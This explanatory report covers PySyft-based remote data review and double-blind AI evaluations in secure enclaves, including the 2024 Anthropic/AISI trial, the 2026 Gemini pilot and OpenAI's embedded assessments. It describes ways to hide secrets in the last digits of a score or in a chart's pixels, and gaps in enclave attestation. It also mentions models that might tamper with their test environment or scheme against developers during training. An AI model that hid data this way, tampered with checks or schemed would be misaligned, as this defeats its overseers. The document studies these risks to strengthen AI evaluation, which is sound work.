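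In both designs, the main protection is a person reading code. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), a Kyoto University paper. The three researchers built a system for sharing school data, based on PySyft's concepts, and tried it with students and researchers. They gave out synthetic data that imitated the real data under differential privacy, instead of ordinary mock data. One of the three, an expert in preventing the disclosure of personal data, reviewed every request.

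In one study, six researchers submitted 40 requests and the expert rejected 11. Some of the rejected requests asked for a scatter plot, or for the smallest or largest value, which can belong to a single pupil. Others had project descriptions that contained little more than "test". Most reviews took less than half an hour. In a later study with 90 undergraduates, the expert reviewed 203 requests, most in under ten minutes.

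At half an hour each, 100 requests would take an expert 50 hours to review. That is feasible for a single audit, but a platform with hundreds of outside researchers would need a team of reviewers. The ten-minute reviews were faster partly because the expert didn't check the code in detail when the output seemed clear from its labels. Ito and colleagues point out that a dishonest researcher could exploit this by putting false labels on private information, but they assumed that nobody would. That assumption is reasonable for undergraduates in a data science course, but a company can't make it about every outsider who asks for access.

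Even correct labels don't guarantee a safe output. The tumour classifier's accuracy on the real data was 0.972027972027972. Only the first three decimals matter to the researcher, so nobody will look at the other twelve. A dishonest function could replace the last four with 1427 to reveal that a certain patient's tumour had a radius of 14.27, and the owner would see an ordinary accuracy of 97 percent. The trick would be visible in the code, but a skilled attacker could spread it over several innocent-looking steps. A chart could hide thousands of values in tiny changes to the colours of its pixels.

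Rounding is a simple defence. Ito and colleagues eventually required it and suggested three significant figures, which would remove the hidden radius. Rounding does not help against someone who combines several legitimate answers, such as the two counts that together reveal whether one person watched a video.

Ito and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant to check requests before submission. In the study with researchers, the assistant used GPT-5.4 and repeatedly rejected one researcher's analysis that the expert then approved. In the undergraduate study, the assistant approved a table that hid the test scores of small groups but showed that the least active group had exactly one student. The expert rejected the table because it revealed that student's inactivity. Newer models may do better, but the assistant was too strict in one case and too lenient in the other, which is a good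 reason to keep a person in charge of reviewing.

OpenMined has not got much further with its own automation. It says on its website that privacy technologies let owners "automatically approve some requests", but its 0.9 documentation described this as an area of active development. Owners had to program any rule that releases only aggregate results, as they did with privacy budgets. The 2026 version lets owners set policies for approving jobs, but manual review is still the default. PySyft can enforce a person's decision, such as which data the code may use and how often, but in most cases it cannot yet make that decision safely.

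### How PySyft compares with its rivals

In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (September 2026), Süwer, Klemm and colleagues compared 14 systems for training models on data from several hospitals. They scored each system against five requirements, and PySyft fully met one.

| Requirement | PySyft's score | Reason given by Süwer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convert every site's data to a common format and check its quality | Not met | PySyft describes data but does not convert it |
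| Keep access secure, logged and under the owner's control | Met | Owners control access and approve computations |
| Store analyses in reusable, versioned form | Partly met | A code request is reusable but has no versioning |
| Find suitable patients across sites without exposing their records | Partly met | Researchers have to look through mock data by hand |
| Link each result to the code, data and approvals behind it | Partly met | A downloaded result loses its link to the code request |

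FL-Net, which Süwer and colleagues built themselves, met all five requirements, and none of the 14 other systems did. They say the comparison is not a ranking. Some of the requirements matter little for an AI audit. For example, a company that opens its own log to auditors doesn't need to match it to the records of ten hospitals.

The full mark for security deserves some caution. The paper's criteria for that mark require encrypted communication, isolated execution and a log of every outside interaction with patient data, but its explanation of PySyft's score covers only the owner's control over access and approvals. Süwer and colleagues also relied on a 2021 book chapter and OpenMined's older documentation, so the score is weak evidence about the virtual environments of the 2026 version.

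The partial mark for traceability matters more for audits, because readers of a published audit need to know which code produced each number. But the mark may be slightly harsh, since several rivals got full marks because researchers use them from notebooks, which keep code and results together, and people commonly use PySyft that way too. The 0.9 server also recorded who submitted and approved each request, but the owner keeps that record, so the public would have to trust the audited company's account of it.

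### Use outside AI audits

OpenMined's website lists active projects with the US Census Bureau, the statistics offices of Italy and Canada, and the United Nations Statistics Division, which aim to show that agencies can analyse restricted data jointly. It also lists work to open legally protected Census Bureau data to researchers, and says that PySyft is the "infrastructure of choice" for Reddit's external researcher programme. These are OpenMined's own descriptions, and an active project may be anything from a demonstration to a service in daily use. Outside AI audits, the confirmed uses are smaller research projects at universities. Ito and colleagues ran PySyft-style requests on real school records, but they call their system a prototype. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026) chose PySyft for predicting which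 students will stay at university, partly because federated learning would require every university to run its own training.

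## AI evaluations in which both sides keep secrets, 2024–2026

An ordinary Datasite hides the owner's assets from the researcher, but the owner can read everything the researcher submits. That is fine when the code calculates an average, but not when a researcher wants to test an AI model with secret questions. The questions have to pass through a server controlled by the company being tested, so the company can read them. It can also read questions sent through its API.

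Evaluators have two reasons to keep their questions secret. The first is contamination. A model that saw the questions during training can do well on the test without the ability or good behaviour the test is meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. This can happen by accident if a company logs an evaluator's prompts and later trains on the log. The second reason is that some questions are sensitive in themselves, such as a government's questions about biological weapons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results.

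The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model, but companies closely guard the weights of their best models. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a company handed over such weights unencrypted to protect an outsider's test. A double-blind evaluation is meant to avoid both disclosures by running the model on the questions inside a secure enclave, a computer that neither side can look into.

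### How an enclave proves what it is running

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. On a normal machine, the company could read the customer's data in memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so an employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

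The software inside the enclave, however, works with the unscrambled data and could send it anywhere. Users therefore need to know what that software is before they upload anything, and attestation lets them check. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. The user checks the signature, confirms that the report is recent, and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. If everything matches, the user sends the data over an encrypted connection tied to that report.

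The user still has to find out which software a hash belongs to. Trask, Messing and colleagues want all the software above the chip's own firmware to be public and reproducible, so that anyone who builds it from the source code gets an identical file with the same hash. A single outsider who got a different hash could then expose a substitution. The firmware is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

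### Two secrets in one machine

This protects one user from the cloud company. To extend it to two users who don't trust each other, OpenMined uses a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short program that takes two bank balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts it in an enclave, and they send their balances only after both have checked the attestation.

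An AI evaluation is harder because each side also has code that it may not want to show. The company's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal how the model works. The evaluator's grading code can reveal what the test checks for. Each side submits its code and private assets through PySyft, and nothing runs until both have approved.

OpenMined's syft-restrict tool lets a party redact parts of its code and checks that the redacted parts use only operations from an allowlist. The list can include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. The evaluator cannot read the redacted code but knows that the code cannot send the prompts to the company.

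The allowlist doesn't prevent every leak. Redacted grading code could use ordinary arithmetic to hide some of the model's weights in the last digits of a score, just as other code could hide a patient's tumour measurement in a classifier's reported accuracy. Strictly limiting the size of the result would help a lot, because a large model's weights take up many gigabytes and a short table of scores could hold only a tiny part of them.

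### The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

OpenMined first tried an enclave evaluation across two organisations in 2024, with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a small-scale test. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, stood in for a confidential government test.

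Anthropic and AISI each ran a Datasite holding a real and a mock version of its asset. The enclave ran on a third computer in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 AI chip. The researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock assets, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The Datasites then sent the real assets to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, returned the results only to the researcher, and shut down.

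The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes writing the evaluation and agreeing on it, even though it had only five questions and none needed protection. With real secrets, lawyers and security teams would probably take far longer. Beers and Toner write that the run took "under two hours", which is consistent with OpenMined's figure of 28 minutes.

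The secrecy was also incomplete. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic had access to the code that AISI used to put questions to the model, although the questions stayed hidden. In a real test, if such code searched the answers for the names of three toxins, for example, the company could guess what the questions were about. The researcher could also see the model's entire architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, whose design is public, but a company would object if the model were new. Redacted code is supposed to fix both problems.

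In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, models or tests must stay confidential. CAISI wants to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards, including standards for measuring AI's effect on productivity. The announcement does not name any company or model to be tested.

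### The evaluations of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first double-blind evaluations with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

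The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
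3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test. For a standard language model, it is enough to name the interface.
5. Both upload their private assets and their code, with redactions if they want them.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with proof that the redacted parts stick to the allowlist, and approves it.
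7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party, or parties, they chose when they submitted it.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

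The public learned nothing about the safety of Gemini. Trask, Messing and colleagues give no score, number of prompts or running time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account, says AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and that nobody published a score. Comparing results on the secret prompts with results on similar public ones could have shown whether contamination was a problem for this model.

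The method's computational overhead is also uncertain. Trask, Messing and colleagues put it at less than 5 percent, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and did not measure it in the pilot. They consider the legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the computation, as in 2024.

Google and OpenMined both call the model "frontier class", which overstates its standing. MINT Research notes that Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model of the Gemini 2.5 family, and its stable version was already a year old. A small model was a sensible choice for a first attempt because it fits on one chip. Running a larger model across many machines would require encrypting the connections between them, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned in 2024 that even the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model.

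### Did the enclave hide the prompts from Google?

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They also co-wrote the technical report, which supports a weaker claim.

The most important gap is in the checking of Google's own code. The allowlist works if the inference code consists of operations from open-source libraries, which an outsider can look up. Gemini's code also used Google's private versions of some operations, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and syft-restrict could not fully check it. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that replacing these parts would have taken too much engineering work for this project, and that AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. AVERI therefore had to trust that the unchecked code would not copy the prompts, although the allowlist was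 meant to replace that kind of trust.

The attestation had weaknesses too. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the operating system used in the enclave, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it and confirm that the published code produces the expected hash. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who suspected Google would still have had to rely partly on its word that the enclave was genuine.

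All of this matters more because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model in this pilot. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not working together against a user. That is normally a reasonable assumption, since a cloud company has little to gain from helping one customer spy on another. Google still could not simply read the encrypted memory, because Intel and NVIDIA made the chips. But it supplied the operating system, the attestation service and some unchecked code inside the enclave, so it may not have needed the manufacturers' help. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains that even with perfect software, enclave users have to trust the hardware's maker, and sophisticated physical attacks remain a threat.

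The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as an employee adding logged prompts to a training set. Accidents may well be the more common cause of contamination, and Google had little reason to cheat on a test whose score would stay private. The pilot gave much weaker protection against a company determined to see the questions, which would matter if a test decided whether a company could release a model.

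Another cloud company could host the enclave, as Microsoft did in 2024. Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on an enclave to protect them, as AVERI relied on one to protect the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues don't propose this. They plan to revisit the problems with the builds, the attestation and the inference code, and to develop enclaves that span many machines and hide a model's architecture. They eventually want the checks to be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

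They also speculate that enclaves could help in testing highly capable models, because if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the system they describe measures software as it loads. To catch later tampering, it would have to keep measuring while the model runs.

None of these improvements would by itself show that Google tested the right model. Google loaded the weights, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe no check that these were the weights customers use. A dishonest company could submit a more cautious version, much as a platform could clean up its log before an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses a possible remedy, in which a company would sign each output in a way that ties it to specific weights. Until that exists, an evaluator could send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public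 product and compare the answers. That would catch a crude substitution, but not a version that differed only on dangerous questions.

### Sending people instead of prompts

While OpenMined was working on audits that kept auditors out of a company's systems, OpenAI began to let some auditors into its own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This arrangement resembles the visits to government data centres that OpenMined wanted to replace, but these visitors can see much more.

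Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the non-profit lab's access. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They can also examine some of OpenAI's private alignment tests, its safety documents and many training transcripts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use.

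Through the enclave, AVERI could find out how a finished model responded to its prompts, but not how Google trained the model, what Google's own tests had found or what its employees did about the results. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which tests through an external interface cannot examine. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo Research argues that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, may appear partway through training and disappear from view before release. A secret test of the final model could miss these signs even if the enclave fully protected the prompts.

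Embedding assessors in a company has other drawbacks. Transluce may use some of its own tests, but only on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and its published terms include no technical barrier preventing OpenAI from seeing those tests. A government with classified questions about weapons would have good reason to prefer an enclave. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further access. A company can host only a limited number of assessors, but it could reuse an enclave setup for many evaluators once its lawyers and engineers had approved it.

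Embedded assessors have so far obtained the better publication terms. Transluce controls what its report says and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). PySyft can send a result to the evaluator alone, so the company can't read it first, but only an agreement can give the evaluator the right to publish it.

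Critics thought OpenAI had promised more access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged "employee-level access" in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the same complaint from many safety researchers.

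An auditor could combine the two methods by using transcripts and internal documents to decide what to test, then running the test in an enclave so that the company cannot train on it. For now, both methods depend on the company's consent. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will partly change this by requiring the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research.
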